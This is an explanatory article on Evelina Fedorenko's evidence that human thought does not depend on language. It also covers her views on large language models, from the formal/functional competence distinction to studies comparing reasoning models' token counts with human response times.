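# Evelina Fedorenko's interviews and talks on whether large language models think

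## Her claim that people do not think in language

Evelina Fedorenko is a cognitive neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who argues that people do not need language to think. Since 2022, journalists and podcast hosts have asked her what this implies about large language models (LLMs), computer models that are trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word and that produce text by doing so. If language and thought are separate in the human brain, fluent text is not by itself a sign of thought. Fedorenko has even likened part of the brain to an early LLM.

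The language network is the set of frontal and temporal brain areas, usually on the left, that respond selectively to language. Fedorenko and others test what it does by studying people with aphasia, the loss of the ability to produce or understand language after brain damage. They also scan healthy people with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow.

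### From Chomsky's class to the scanner

Fedorenko at first expected the opposite result. As an undergraduate she took a class with Noam Chomsky, the MIT linguist who has argued since the 1960s that people use language for reasoning. "I really liked the idea," she told The New York Times (2024), though the lack of evidence for it puzzled her. In Quanta Magazine's interview *The Polyglot Neuroscientist Resolving How the Brain Parses Language* (2025), she said she had expected to find general machinery that handled nested structure in language, mathematics, music and parts of social understanding. By 2011, she said, the data clearly showed instead that every part of the language system served language in particular, and she changed her view.

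When she began this work in 2009, published brain scans seemed to support Chomsky, because the regions that language requires were also active during reasoning and arithmetic. The scans were misleading because researchers had averaged all their volunteers into one composite brain. Language areas sit in slightly different places in different people, often right beside areas with other functions, so in a composite one person's language area can overlap another person's arithmetic area, and a single region appears to do both. Fedorenko collected enough data from each volunteer to map each brain separately.

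### The two lines of evidence

The scanning work has two steps, and the first, called a "localizer", finds each volunteer's language areas. The volunteer reads ordinary sentences ("nobody could have predicted the earthquake") and strings of pronounceable nonsense ("u bizby acworrily mape las pome"). Both require reading, but only the sentences have meaning and grammar, so the areas that respond more to the sentences are that person's language areas. The localizer takes a few minutes, and it also works by comparing speech with speech played backwards, as Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) explain in *The language network as a natural kind…*.

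In the second step, the same person does sums, holds things in memory, reads computer code or works out what somebody else believes, while the researchers measure activity in the language areas they have already identified. If people think with words and grammar, these areas should be active during at least some of the tasks. In their 2024 *Nature* review article, *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson describe the language areas as "largely 'silent'" in every kind of thinking tested so far. Other areas respond instead. For sums, code and many puzzles, these belong to the multiple demand network, a set of brain areas active in many kinds of difficult problem solving.

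The word "largely" matters because pictures of events also engaged the language areas in a 2021 experiment by Anna Ivanova and colleagues, which the *Nature* article cites, though less than sentences about the same events did. Activity in an area on a scan does not establish that the task depends on that area.

Brain damage can show whether thinking requires language. In the same 2021 experiment, people whose language areas were damaged judged the pictures as well as healthy people did. Fedorenko and colleagues describe many similar cases in which people with severe aphasia have lost vocabulary and grammar but can still do arithmetic and algebra, reason about causes, find their way around and infer what another person thinks, if the problems are presented without words. Some other brain injuries leave speech intact but damage problem solving, so having language does not guarantee being able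 to reason.

Many patients lose both language and reasoning, and some researchers have found that patients with worse aphasia score worse on reasoning tests. Fedorenko and her co-authors attribute this to the brain areas for language and reasoning being next to each other, so that a single stroke can damage both. For that reason, one patient who has lost language but can still reason is more informative than a large group who have partly lost both abilities.

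### Logic without words

Researchers had studied formal logic less closely than arithmetic, although scholars have particularly stressed the role of language in logic. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026) studied it with both methods in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning…*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026. Fedorenko supervised the study, and Hope Kean is a postdoctoral researcher in her laboratory.

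The two patients, S.A., aged 78, and G.S., aged 50, had large injuries to the left frontal and temporal areas of the brain. Both were injured in their forties, one by a stroke and the other by an infection under the skull. They scored at or near chance on tests of grammar, and had marked difficulty telling who had splashed whom in a sentence such as "The diver splashed the dolphin".

Their first task was a game with lists of numbers. The player sees a list and what a hidden rule has turned it into, say 5, 7 turning into 7, 5, 7. The player then gets a new list, writes down what the same rule would produce, learns whether the answer was right, and tries another. A rule might add two to every number, drop the repeats, or rotate the list by three places. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. found 39 of 40. Forty people of similar age without brain damage played the same game with ten rules each,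 and neither patient's score differed significantly from theirs. *Separating logic and language* (Michalowski, 2026) reports that both patients could also use gestures or sketches to convey the rules they had worked out.

In the second task, taken from a standard intelligence test, the patients saw an array of geometric patterns with one missing and chose the missing pattern from five candidates. The two patients solved 25 and 26 of the 30 problems, about two standard deviations above the average for their ages in the test's published norms.

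In the scanning half of the study, 29 healthy adults took part. Seventeen did the number game, 17 did a pattern task and 23 did a task with syllogisms. Each task compared demanding reasoning with an easier version. In the number game, for instance, participants either discovered a rule or applied one that the experimenters had just revealed. An easy syllogism was "If the block is large, it is not yellow; the block is large; so it is not yellow." A hard one kept the first premise but concluded from the block being yellow that it was not large.

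The language areas responded no more to hard syllogisms or patterns than to easy ones. Discovering a number rule produced a small, statistically reliable rise, but the difference between sentences and nonsense was more than four times as large, and the response during rule discovery was no higher than the response to nonsense words. The extra effort increased activity in the multiple demand network for numbers and patterns, and in a different group of frontal and parietal areas for syllogisms.

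Syllogisms consist of sentences, and the language areas were about as active during the syllogism task as with any other sentences. Harder deduction did not increase that activity. Kean and her co-authors take this to mean that the language areas parse the problem and pass it on to whatever solves it.

Two patients are enough to refute the claim that adults *need* language for this kind of reasoning, provided they really have lost language. The researchers wanted profound cases, which are rare, because with milder ones a sceptic could say that the surviving language tissue had done the reasoning. Two patients cannot show how often reasoning survives, or whether language helps people reason when they still have it. The patients also could not attempt the syllogisms, which require reading. The pattern task mixes deduction with guessing at rules, so the only evidence on deduction alone comes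 from the scanner. "Either method alone leaves room for alternative explanations," Kean said in Dolan's *Neuroscientists demonstrate that logical reasoning does not require language* (2026).

Both patients had also used language for more than forty years before they lost it, and Kean and colleagues leave open whether a child could learn to reason logically without it. The nearest evidence concerns deaf children of hearing parents, some of whom spend years of childhood with almost no access to language. Fedorenko and colleagues report that these children can still learn mathematics and reason about relations and causes, though some aspects of their reasoning are delayed. The delays fit Fedorenko's explanation that such children miss much information about the world, but also fit the view that language helps build some reasoning skills.

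### What language is for, and what thoughts are made of

The *Nature* article concludes that language in modern humans is mainly a tool for communication and "reflects, rather than gives rise to" the sophistication of human thought. Part of the support is that languages have features of an efficient code. Frequent words tend to be short, and across 37 languages, grammatically linked words are closer together than would be expected by chance.

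Chomsky has long argued from ambiguity that language is not designed for communication, since a system for communicating would not have so many words with several meanings. Fedorenko and colleagues argue that ambiguity supports the opposite conclusion. Thoughts do not seem ambiguous to the person having them, so a medium of thought has no use for ambiguity, but speakers benefit from it because they can reuse short words and leave out whatever the listener already knows. In a rejoinder from Chomsky's side, *Language Is a "Quite Useless" Tool*, Watumull maintains that language creates thoughts. The evidence from ambiguity shows that languages suit communication, but it would not rule out a second use in private thinking. To rule that out, the argument depends on the evidence from patients and brain scans.

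Nautilus asked Fedorenko by email what thoughts consist of for *Do We Think in Pictures, Words, or… Code?*, published on 9 November 2026. She answered that much of human thought, and perhaps some animal thought, can be construed as pieces of computer code, and added, "So, actually not pictures or words." She said this was the field's current best guess, not her own hypothesis.

The guess is a version of the language of thought hypothesis, which holds that thoughts have a structured, code-like form that need not be that of any spoken language. In the number game, for example, a person who grasps "reverse the list" holds something like a very short program, built from simpler operations, that can run on any list. The version Fedorenko named, the *probabilistic* language of thought, adds degrees of certainty to such programs. She complained that the name "language of thought" had added to the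 confusion between language and thinking. As a working test, she suggested that something counts as a single, discrete thought if a person can translate it into symbols, either a sentence or a bit of a program, and she allowed that some thoughts are too half-formed to pass.

The claim that people do not think in words is better supported than the claim that they do not think in pictures, because the experiments bear directly on the first. On the second, Kean and colleagues describe several still-viable explanations, including the idea that people reason by building spatial models of a situation in the mind's eye, and they leave the choice between them to future imaging studies. The 2024 *Nature* article listed whether thinking uses symbols at all as an open question.

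Nautilus also asked Fedorenko why so many people hear themselves thinking in words. She replied that complex thought cannot depend critically on inner speech, because "a non-trivial fraction of humans report no such percepts". This argument relies on people's reports about their own minds, which are weaker evidence than brain lesions or scans, and it concerns only whether inner speech is necessary. She treated its role in people who have it often as unsettled, and pointed to research that Ivanova is now doing at Georgia Tech.

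### Two objections

Guy Dove, a philosopher at the University of Louisville, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Fedorenko and her co-authors were going too far in excluding language from thought, especially complex thought. "When we're thinking about democracy, we might rehearse conversations about democracy," he said. Dove agrees that people can have thoughts without language, but he claims that language can enhance them.

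The *Nature* article, published the same day, grants some of this, saying that words can make certain tasks easier, for instance by reducing a picture of nine objects to "nine". But the numeral 9 works just as well, and working with numerals does not engage the language areas. In their 2026 paper, Kean, Fedorenko and their colleagues add that words, like digits or diagrams, let people record the intermediate results of a computation that happens elsewhere. They say nobody knows whether words do this better than other symbols. Dove's example has not been tested either. The studies use sums, puzzles, navigation and simple social inferences, none of which resembles thinking about democracy, and one would expect words to matter most for a concept that people learn almost entirely through talk and reading. Fedorenko holds that those who think so should name a task on which it would show.

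The other objection goes to the language network itself. Drijvers, Small and Skipper (2025), in *Language is widely distributed throughout the brain*, a letter to *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, argue that no small, fixed set of areas houses language. If they are right, quiet in Fedorenko's areas during a logic puzzle would not show that language was idle, since it might be at work somewhere else. (The evidence from aphasia would suffer less, because what it rests on is patients' failure at grammar, wherever in the brain grammar may be.)

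They make two main charges. The first is that the localizer is circular because it defines the network by its response to language and then tests the same regions for selectivity to language. The second is that the method averages over tens of thousands of voxels, the small cubes of tissue that a scanner measures, which makes the network look more uniform and more specialized than it is. They add that reading isolated sentences in a scanner is little like everyday language use, which involves faces, gestures and other people.

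The journal printed a reply by Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev straight after the letter. Fedorenko (2025) also responded on Bluesky on 6 January 2025, the day the letter went online. She agreed that many parts of the brain respond to language, and pointed out that much of the review criticised in the letter was about them. She defends selectivity, meaning that the areas in her network respond to language and to little else. To the objection about averaging, she answered that her regions comprise tens of voxels, not tens of thousands, and that single voxels show the same consistently high response to language. She also wrote that the network's cells and voxels "are only driven by linguistic inputs", which is a stronger claim than the 2021 experiment with pictures supports.

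The charge of circularity seems the weaker of the two. Choosing areas because they respond more to sentences than to nonsense does not guarantee that they will not respond to arithmetic. They could have done so, and Fedorenko once expected them to. The case also does not need sharp borders, since Fedorenko and colleagues had written in the review that their arguments are compatible with gradual changes from one area to the next.

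Later work addresses the charge more directly. Cory Shain of Stanford University and Fedorenko looked for the network in nearly 1,200 people without using the localizer, by sorting each person's brain into areas whose activity rises and falls together. Nautilus' *We May Have Finally Identified the Brain's Language Network* (2026) reported in August that they found it even in scans of people doing tasks that had nothing to do with language. Drijvers and her co-authors have gained some support on how far language spreads through the brain. MIT has since announced that Fedorenko's own group, using scans of more than 700 people, identified 17 more regions that appear to play a role in language, scattered through the cerebellum, the hippocampus and the cortex. They make up about 5 percent of the brain's volume. "You don't need that much of the brain to do language," Fedorenko said.

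## What she said about language models from 2022 to 2024

In 2022 Fedorenko began to describe LLMs roughly as machines that have the equivalent of the brain's language system and nothing else. Such a machine is possible in principle if a small part of the brain handles language and that part does no arithmetic or logic. Her fullest account of this view is in the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 144 Emily M. Bender and Ev Fedorenko*, released on 17 August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. The other guest, Emily Bender, is a computational linguist at the University of Washington who holds that LLMs do not understand the text they produce. The two agreed on so much that it was 49 minutes before Bender announced "a point of disagreement finally".

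### Why fluent text is not evidence of thought

Bender raised the subject by saying that people taken in by language models credit them with an inner life because the models produce language. She added that language is one of the main ways we learn about the inner lives of others, "but that doesn't mean that the language itself is the inner life." Fedorenko replied, "That's exactly right," and gave her reasons.

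Fedorenko said it is a fallacy to assume that whatever produces coherent sentences is thinking. In daily life, such sentences come from people, who have thoughts, and listeners are right to look for intentions behind the words because they could not otherwise work out what a speaker means. But a system can learn how words go together from text alone, including points of syntax that some linguists had thought nobody could learn from experience, and can then produce coherent sentences without the other abilities that accompany language in a human brain. She added that fluency is an unreliable sign of thought even in people, since some speak eloquently with little thought behind it: "We've seen it in politics a lot in the last years."

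This argument removes one reason for believing that LLMs think, but it isn't evidence that they don't, because a fluent system might also think. To judge whether they do, Fedorenko relied on how the models of 2022 performed. She said some of their knowledge of the world seemed "quite brittle" and did not always generalize as human knowledge does. New models could overturn that observation without affecting the argument about fluency.

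In 2022, a Google engineer claimed that LaMDA, the company's conversational model, had a sense of self. Kyle Mahowald, a linguist at the University of Texas at Austin, and Ivanova then made the same argument to general readers in an article for The Conversation. The credit line names Fedorenko as one of four contributors, and MIT News lists her among the authors, so she evidently supported the argument, though the wording may not be hers.

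The writers asked GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to continue the phrase "Peanut butter and pineapples". It produced a plausible recommendation about sweet and savory flavors. They then tried "Peanut butter and feathers taste great together because", and GPT-3 replied that both had a nutty flavor and that the creaminess of the peanut butter offset the texture of the feather. They used the example to show that GPT-3 could write nonsense as fluently as sense. It is weak evidence about GPT-3's abilities, because the prompt already includes the claim that feathers taste great, and a person told to finish the sentence might well play along.

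The article also describes how the same habit harms people. Listeners often judge those with foreign accents, stutters or low-prestige dialects to be less intelligent because they infer poor thought from unusual speech. The patients with aphasia who solve logic puzzles are an extreme example of how wrong that inference can be.

Fedorenko put the question more formally in the abstract of a talk for AMLD, a machine-learning conference. She wrote that evidence from patients and scans shows that language is not necessary for thinking, but "could language be sufficient for complex ..." The abstract is undated, though it uses the vocabulary of a paper that first circulated in January 2023. Whether language is necessary for thought and whether it is sufficient are separate questions. Studying patients who reason without language doesn't show whether a system with little besides language could reason.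 People whose injuries spare speech but damage problem solving are more relevant, but they show only that the *human* language system does not produce reasoning by itself. A machine trained on far more text than any person could read might get further.

### Formal and functional competence

She answered by separating two things that people mean by being good at language. She developed the distinction with Mahowald, Ivanova and three other co-authors in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, the paper that vocabulary comes from, which *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published in March 2024. According to the McGovern Institute's *Researchers reveal roadmap for AI innovation in brain and language learning*, ChatGPT came out while they were finishing the January 2023 preprint, and they updated the argument to cover the newer models.

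Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language. It includes knowing which strings could be words, how words combine, and enough about their meanings to know where they fit. It lets an English speaker write "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" with "are", even though the singular "bedroom" comes right before the verb. Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language to do things in the world. It draws on reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of the situation in a story or conversation, and working out what other people think and want. The human brain's language network supports formal competence, while functional competence also needs other systems.

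In one example from the paper, language models had learned the form of a fairly odd English construction, "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but could not use it reliably. If told that the syntax was better, they could have trouble concluding that the semantics was better too.

Mahowald and colleagues write that language models gained formal competence in English around the time of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Asked to continue "The meaning of life is", a type of network standard in the mid-2010s produced "the tradition of the ancient human reproduction". GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that made little sense, and GPT-3 wrote a reply that could have come from a person. Models can also learn grammar from much less text than the whole internet. One trained on about as much language as a child might hear scored 86 percent on a test of telling grammatical from ungrammatical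 sentences, where people score 89.

The results on functional competence, which date from before 2024, were patchy. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but was unreliable with three digits, and GPT-4 did well on sums with small numbers but not large ones. Getting a model to write out intermediate steps helped but did not make it reliable. Some researchers reported that when a story had one character move an object while another was away, models could predict where the absent character would look for it. When others added simple controls, such as having someone tell that character about the move, the models' scores fell below chance.

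The paper describes two fallacies. One is inferring thought from fluent language. The other is inferring bad language from bad thinking, which critics of LLMs do when they cite failed sums as proof that LLMs are poor models of human language. "Give language models a break," Mahowald and colleagues write, since the human language network can't do sums either.

They also said that language-based models could achieve functional competence, because people put so much of what they know into text. But they argued that predicting the next word did not seem to be enough, and that developers had already begun to add other kinds of training and outside tools. The New York Times reported in June 2024 that Mahowald suspected LLMs were starting to mimic the brain's language network but falling short on reasoning.

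### A language module with other systems attached

On the podcast in 2022, the host asked Fedorenko what language models needed besides greater size. She said that making the models larger might be reasonable for a system that solves problems, though it harmed the environment. For a system that can *think*, she said, it seemed "a little bit misguided potentially" to expect that language alone would be enough. She traced that expectation to the belief that language is what made humans smart.

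She said the brain divides the labor, presumably because this saves energy and computation. In her view, existing LLMs were already "a working decent language module ish", and engineers could build other systems to do mathematics, handle computer code, or reason about people and the physical world, then work on the interfaces between them. She thought this might be a more efficient way to reach general intelligence than building ever larger language models, though she allowed that some of it might come through language anyway.

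Her distinction between solving problems and thinking is hard to reconcile with the research on aphasia, where patients' ability to solve problems is the evidence that they can think. She did not say what more a machine would have to do. The analogy with the brain is also weaker as a forecast than as a suggestion. A brain has to run on very little energy and fit inside a skull, so its design may not be the only one that works, or the best one for a data center.

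In the 2024 paper, Mahowald and colleagues go further and suggest that models which succeed at real-life language use "will need to be modular". They say engineers can build the modules in, for instance by connecting an LLM to a calculator or having it translate a question into code for a separate program to run. Specialized parts can also form on their own while a single network is trained. They accept that a system without modules could in theory behave the same way.

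Because the proposal allows modules to form by themselves, the success of a single large network does not refute it. Testing it requires looking inside the network to see whether different parts handle language and reasoning, which the paper lists as an open question. Ivanova was readier to claim support for the proposal, telling the McGovern Institute that OpenAI's plug-ins, which let its models call on outside services, were "very similar to what we suggest". In the same release, Fedorenko said that the distinction between language and thought is "conceptually important" for evaluating and improving LLMs.

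Bender's first disagreement with the modular plan was about the language module. LLMs "capture some things about language," she said, "but they don't capture enough." In her view, a language pairs forms with meanings, and people use it to work out what others intend to communicate. A model trained on strings of words learns patterns that look like syntax and word meaning, but it gets no intentions and no connection to the world outside the text. Fedorenko and her co-authors include what words mean and how those meanings combine in formal competence, but they assign intentions and general knowledge to other systems. So Bender and Fedorenko could agree about everything a given LLM does and still disagree about whether it has mastered language.

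Bender also saw no value in building a general intelligence, a criticism she aimed less at Fedorenko than at others in the field. She preferred tools for particular jobs, such as matching patients to clinical trials, searching case law for precedents, or translating. Fedorenko called this a great point. She said that she was not an engineer and did not need to build tools, but that a general system modeled on the brain would let scientists ask how the language system passes information to other systems, such as one for logical reasoning. Bender did not object to scientific models, but said that most people trying to build general intelligence had other motives, and Fedorenko agreed.

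### How much a system can learn from words

Fedorenko thought text contains more information about the world than Bender did. She argued that the patterns of language carry a lot of this information because people talk about what they think, see and feel. Her main example was people born blind, whose knowledge of how colors relate to one another is very similar to that of sighted people. They also understand the difference between a *glance* and a *glare*. She concluded that much of what people learn by seeing can also be learned from the way they talk. She said that whether a model needs a body that can perceive and act is "an empirical question".

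Bender objected to the comparison, though not to the findings. Promoters of LLMs had been likening the models to deafblind people, which she found dehumanizing. She agreed that learning a language requires no particular sense, but thought it probably requires some experience of the physical and social world. People born blind still touch and hear things and grow up among people who talk to them. Their knowledge of color shows that sight isn't necessary, but it doesn't show whether text alone is enough.

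### The first "model organism"

Fedorenko's best-known remark from this period comes from *You Don't Need Words to Think*, an interview by Gary Stix that Scientific American published online on 17 October 2024 and printed in March 2025 under another title. She said that "GPT-2 and its successors" do language very well but are "not so good at thinking". She added that this fitted the idea that a language system alone does not make anyone think. She revised her view of the models after reasoning models appeared.

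The fit she mentioned is modest support at best. Many things might have made early LLMs reason badly, including their size and how companies trained them. Her conclusion about people never depended on these models.

In the same interview she called LLMs the first "model organism" for the neuroscience of language. Biologists learn about humans from mice and fruit flies, but no other species has language, so researchers in this field could study only the human brain. Researchers may not deprive a child of language to see what happens, but they can train a model on restricted text, or on speech instead of writing, and check whether its behavior and internal states become more like a person's. On the podcast in 2022 she mentioned a postdoctoral researcher who had just joined her laboratory to do this kind of work, with training closer to a child's experience.

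This use of LLMs rests largely on a finding in *The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021). Fedorenko was one of the senior authors. The researchers tested 43 language models against recordings of brain activity. They gave each model the same sentences that volunteers had read or heard, and recorded the activity of its internal units. For part of the material, they used linear regression to find the weighted sum of those units that best matched the response at each point in a person's language network. They then used the same weights to predict the brain's response to the rest, and measured how well the predictions correlated with the recordings.

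Brain recordings are noisy, so no model could predict them perfectly. The researchers estimated the highest correlation the noise would allow and divided each model's correlation by that ceiling. The largest version of GPT-2 came close to 100 percent of the ceiling on two sets of recordings made while people read sentences. On recordings of people listening to five-minute stories, it reached 32 percent. Across the 43 models, those better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better, but scores on other language tasks, such as judging grammar, were not related to how well a model matched the brain.

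Fedorenko told Scientific American, in *The Brain Guesses What Word Comes…*, "I did not think this would happen in my lifetime." She was more careful in Axios' *AI hints at how the brain processes language* (2021), where she called the result "very suggestive" but not direct evidence of how the brain processes language.

The ceilings were low, which is a reason for caution about these scores. The highest of the three was 0.32, so a score near 100 percent of that ceiling means a raw correlation of about 0.3. The comparable ceiling for single cells in the monkey visual system is 0.82. Untrained models also did surprisingly well. The same version of GPT-2 with random weights averaged about 51 percent, so part of the match cannot come from anything the model had learned about language.

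A more general problem is that the regression can use anything in the model that varies along with the brain's response. If both the model and the brain represent what individual words mean, one will predict the other, even if they then use those meanings quite differently. Fedorenko made this point herself on the podcast, saying that finding a similarity between two sets of representations "doesn't mean that they're doing things in the same way, but it's a window". In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth similarly suggest that models trained to predict words match the brain because they discover generally useful features of language, and that the brain need not be predicting words at all.

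Later tests have given more reason for doubt. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used scans of 112 people listening to *The Little Prince* in English, Mandarin or French. Language models predicted brain activity in all three languages. But models that take account of context did not consistently beat a much simpler method that gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence. Such methods had done badly in the 2021 study. Yang and colleagues averaged activity within standard regions across the whole brain instead of locating each person's language network, which may explain some of the difference.

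Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, compared models with decoys, such as random numbers or the model's own activity shifted in time. The models improved on a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but none of the comparisons passed once the decoys were included. Jia used different recordings than the 2021 study did, and relatively few of them were complete enough for every test. He does not extend his conclusion to all language models.

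The best evidence on the other side comes from an experiment that used the match to change brain activity. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) recounts how Greta Tuckute, who co-wrote the 2021 study, and her colleagues raised or lowered activity in people's language networks with sentences an LLM had picked out for that purpose. This would be harder to do if the match were a chance correlation. It shows that the model contains information about what excites the network, though not that the two process a sentence by the same steps.

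A match of this kind is only a beginning for the question Fedorenko most wanted to answer, which was how language connects to thought. She explained on the podcast that fMRI covers the whole brain but is limited for studying this question, while electrodes inside the skull rarely sample both the language network and a reasoning area in the same patient. In Scientific American, she proposed connecting an LLM to a symbolic problem-solving system, such as a math app, and studying how the two could interact. Researchers can record everything that passes between two programs, but they would still have to show that the brain's systems exchange anything similar.

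## What she said after reasoning models appeared, 2025 and 2026

Fedorenko said in MIT News' *The cost of thinking* on 19 November 2025 that she had changed her mind about what neural networks could do. Until recently, she said, she was among those who thought the networks were very good at perception and language but that ones able to reason were "a long ways off". Then reasoning models arrived, and "they seem to do much better at a lot of these thinking tasks", such as solving math problems and writing computer code. In October 2024 she had told Scientific American that LLMs were "not so good at thinking".

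What she gave up was a forecast. Her claims about people and about fluent text stayed as they were.

A reasoning model is an LLM that developers train further to work through problems in steps before it answers. The earlier training teaches the model to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In the added stage, the model attempts many problems whose answers can be checked, writing out a long run of steps before each answer. The training procedure rewards correct answers by making the steps that led to them more likely in future, and it makes steps that led to wrong answers less likely. Nobody has to supply the steps. "The models explore the problem space themselves," said Andrea Gregor de Varda, a postdoctoral researcher in Fedorenko's laboratory. He said that models had needed "more space" for the computations that hard problems require, and that they did far better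 once they could break a problem into parts.

In 2022 Fedorenko doubted that language alone would produce a system that thinks. The success of reasoning models doesn't contradict that doubt, since they also get a second kind of training. Their success is stronger evidence against her suggestion that engineers might do better to build separate systems for mathematics, code and social reasoning and then connect them, because developers made a lot of progress by training the same network further.

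### Response times and tokens

She was speaking about a study published the same day in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, by de Varda, Fedorenko and three colleagues. They gave the same problems to people and to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to see whether the problems that took people the most effort also took the model the most. They measured people's effort by response time, down to the millisecond. Timing the model would mostly have measured its hardware, so they counted the tokens it wrote before answering.

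An early version of the study covered four kinds of problem, and the published one covers seven. They include sums in digits and in words, syllogisms, judgments about whether statements are consistent, and inferences about relations (if A is above B and B is above C, where is A?). They also include intuitive judgments about what caused what in short stories, and the ARC puzzles, in which the solver works out a transformation from pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. Hu and Wang (2026) reused all of these except ARC in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. Their six sets contain 448 problems, with 24 to 310 people per set.

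Within each type of problem, DeepSeek-R1 tended to generate more tokens on the problems that took people longer. Hu and Wang report an average correlation of 0.57, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That accounts for about a third of the variation between problems of the same type. Across types, the correlation between average human time and average token count was 0.97. Arithmetic took people the least time and the model the fewest tokens, and ARC took the most of both.

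The higher correlation is based on only seven data points, and one type of problem that takes much more reasoning than the others could raise it a lot. Hu and Wang still found a correlation of about 0.89 without the ARC grid puzzles and with two OpenAI models instead of DeepSeek-R1, so the puzzles don't fully explain the result. De Varda and colleagues also repeated their result in five more reasoning models.

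Fedorenko told MIT News that she found "some convergence" between models and people "really quite striking" because nobody had aimed for it. "People who build these models don't care if they do it like humans," she said, explaining that they want correct answers under all sorts of conditions.

### Why equal costs need not mean equal processes

A clerk putting name cards in order and a computer sorting a list will both take longer over a thousand names than over ten because there is more work to do, so this similarity doesn't show that they use the same method. Dujmović made a similar objection, comparing a bird with a car, in one of several letters that PNAS printed about the study. According to Hu and Wang, de Varda and colleagues replied that they were defending the match as an empirical fact at the "rational" level, which concerns how a system with limited resources should allocate them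 to a task and leaves open which steps it follows.

The MIT News article is more strongly worded. It says that, according to de Varda and Fedorenko, the match shows one way in which reasoning models are "thinking like humans". That phrase is the writer's paraphrase; the closest Fedorenko comes in her quoted words is "some convergence". The article also lists questions the researchers still want to answer, which cover most of what "thinking like humans" would ordinarily mean: whether the models represent information as the brain does, how those representations turn into solutions, and whether the models can handle problems that need knowledge of the world not spelled out in their training texts.

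Fedorenko's own work gives another reason for caution in comparing people's response times with models' token counts. She told Nautilus in November 2026 that people use different parts of the brain to reason about gravity, other people's beliefs and abstract relations. Response time doesn't distinguish between these processes, and a token count could likewise fail to distinguish between different processes inside a model. Nancy Kanwisher, the MIT neuroscientist with whom Fedorenko began her work on brain imaging, has seen models trained only on images develop responses specific to faces and places, as the brain does, although the models don't use them for social interaction or navigation. "You can have these shockingly similar things for very different reasons," she told the McGovern Institute (2026).

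The sharpest criticism came from an experiment by Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026). In *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, they took six of the seven tasks and varied how much one of the OpenAI models wrote before answering. Removing the written steps completely made very little difference to its accuracy on five of the six tasks. They also found that the model wrote about as much for sums with one-digit numbers as for sums with two-digit numbers, which take people longer. Their explanation is that developers train these models on examples in which harder problems have longer worked solutions, and that the models reproduce this pattern without needing the extra steps.

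If a model can do without its written steps, their number is a doubtful measure of how much work the answer took. But the problems may have been too easy for that model, which would leave the steps little to contribute. De Varda and colleagues replied that the written reasoning is linked to accuracy and follows the complexity of the problem. Hu and Wang's results support the claim about complexity. They compared sums that were harder in one of four ways: subtracting instead of adding, carrying a digit, including a third number or using two-digit numbers. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the harder sums led to more tokens. Vankov and his co-authors had used only 12 sums for their comparison of digits. Still, Hu and Wang counted only whether harder sums led to more tokens, and a model can write slightly more for every harder sum without matching the size of the human difference.

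Hu and Wang's main result is that the correlation with human times stays the same whether they set the model to low, medium or high effort. This result is weaker than it looks, because the setting hardly changed how much the models wrote, least of all on arithmetic. They also describe earlier work by Hu and colleagues that is more telling. Developers often make a smaller model by training it to imitate the written reasoning of a bigger one. In the earlier work, the smaller models kept the form of extended reasoning, but their average correlation with human times was 0.34, against 0.64 for the models they had learned from. If copying long solutions to hard problems were enough to produce the match, the smaller models' correlation should have been higher.

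Reading time is another complication, since a story takes longer to read than an arithmetic problem. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, removed the effect of length statistically. He used 160 very short stories, each with a beginning, an end and two possible explanations of what happened in between. In one, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and at the end "they had to make it seem like part of the act". Either he jumped up in front of everyone or his phone rang during a performance. The form of such a problem doesn't show how hard it is, so a model cannot simply have learned to give long answers to problems of a certain form.

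Arthur timed 120 people and tested seven reasoning models, all of which wrote more on the stories that took people longer. The correlations ranged from 0.23 to 0.55, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33. The same stories were also difficult for people and models. People chose correctly 83 percent of the time on stories that DeepSeek-R1 got right, but only 48 percent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, on stories it got wrong.

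But Arthur also tested DeepSeek-V3, the counterpart of DeepSeek-R1 without the reasoning training, and told it to think step by step. Its correlation was 0.20, and the difference between the two models was not statistically reliable. This casts some doubt on the idea that rewarding correct answers is what makes a model's effort resemble a person's, though with 160 stories the test could have missed a real difference.

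The match also has limits. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) compared people's response times with models' token counts on 50 made-up words. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more about the words that took people longer, but the results did not support a general correspondence across reasoning models. This is weaker evidence against a claim about *reasoning* than it might seem, because the spelling and sound of an invented word may slow people down more than any problem to solve.

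### Are the written steps the thinking?

De Varda told MIT News that when a reasoning model writes out its steps, "it's as if they were talking to themselves." But the steps often contain mistakes or nonsense even when the final answer is correct, so he thinks the real computation probably takes place in "an abstract, non-linguistic representation space", much as people think without using language.

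De Varda made this remark, but it fits Fedorenko's view that inner speech is unnecessary for complex thought. A right answer after faulty steps shows that the words are not a complete record of what the model did, but the model may still have used some of them. Vankov and his co-authors found that accuracy barely changed when they removed the written steps. They were criticizing the token count, but their finding also supports de Varda's view, because it suggests that much of the work on those tasks happened outside the written steps. De Varda and colleagues answered a related objection by saying that the steps need not be faithful to account for the cost of thinking. What people say when they think aloud doesn't fully reveal their reasoning either.

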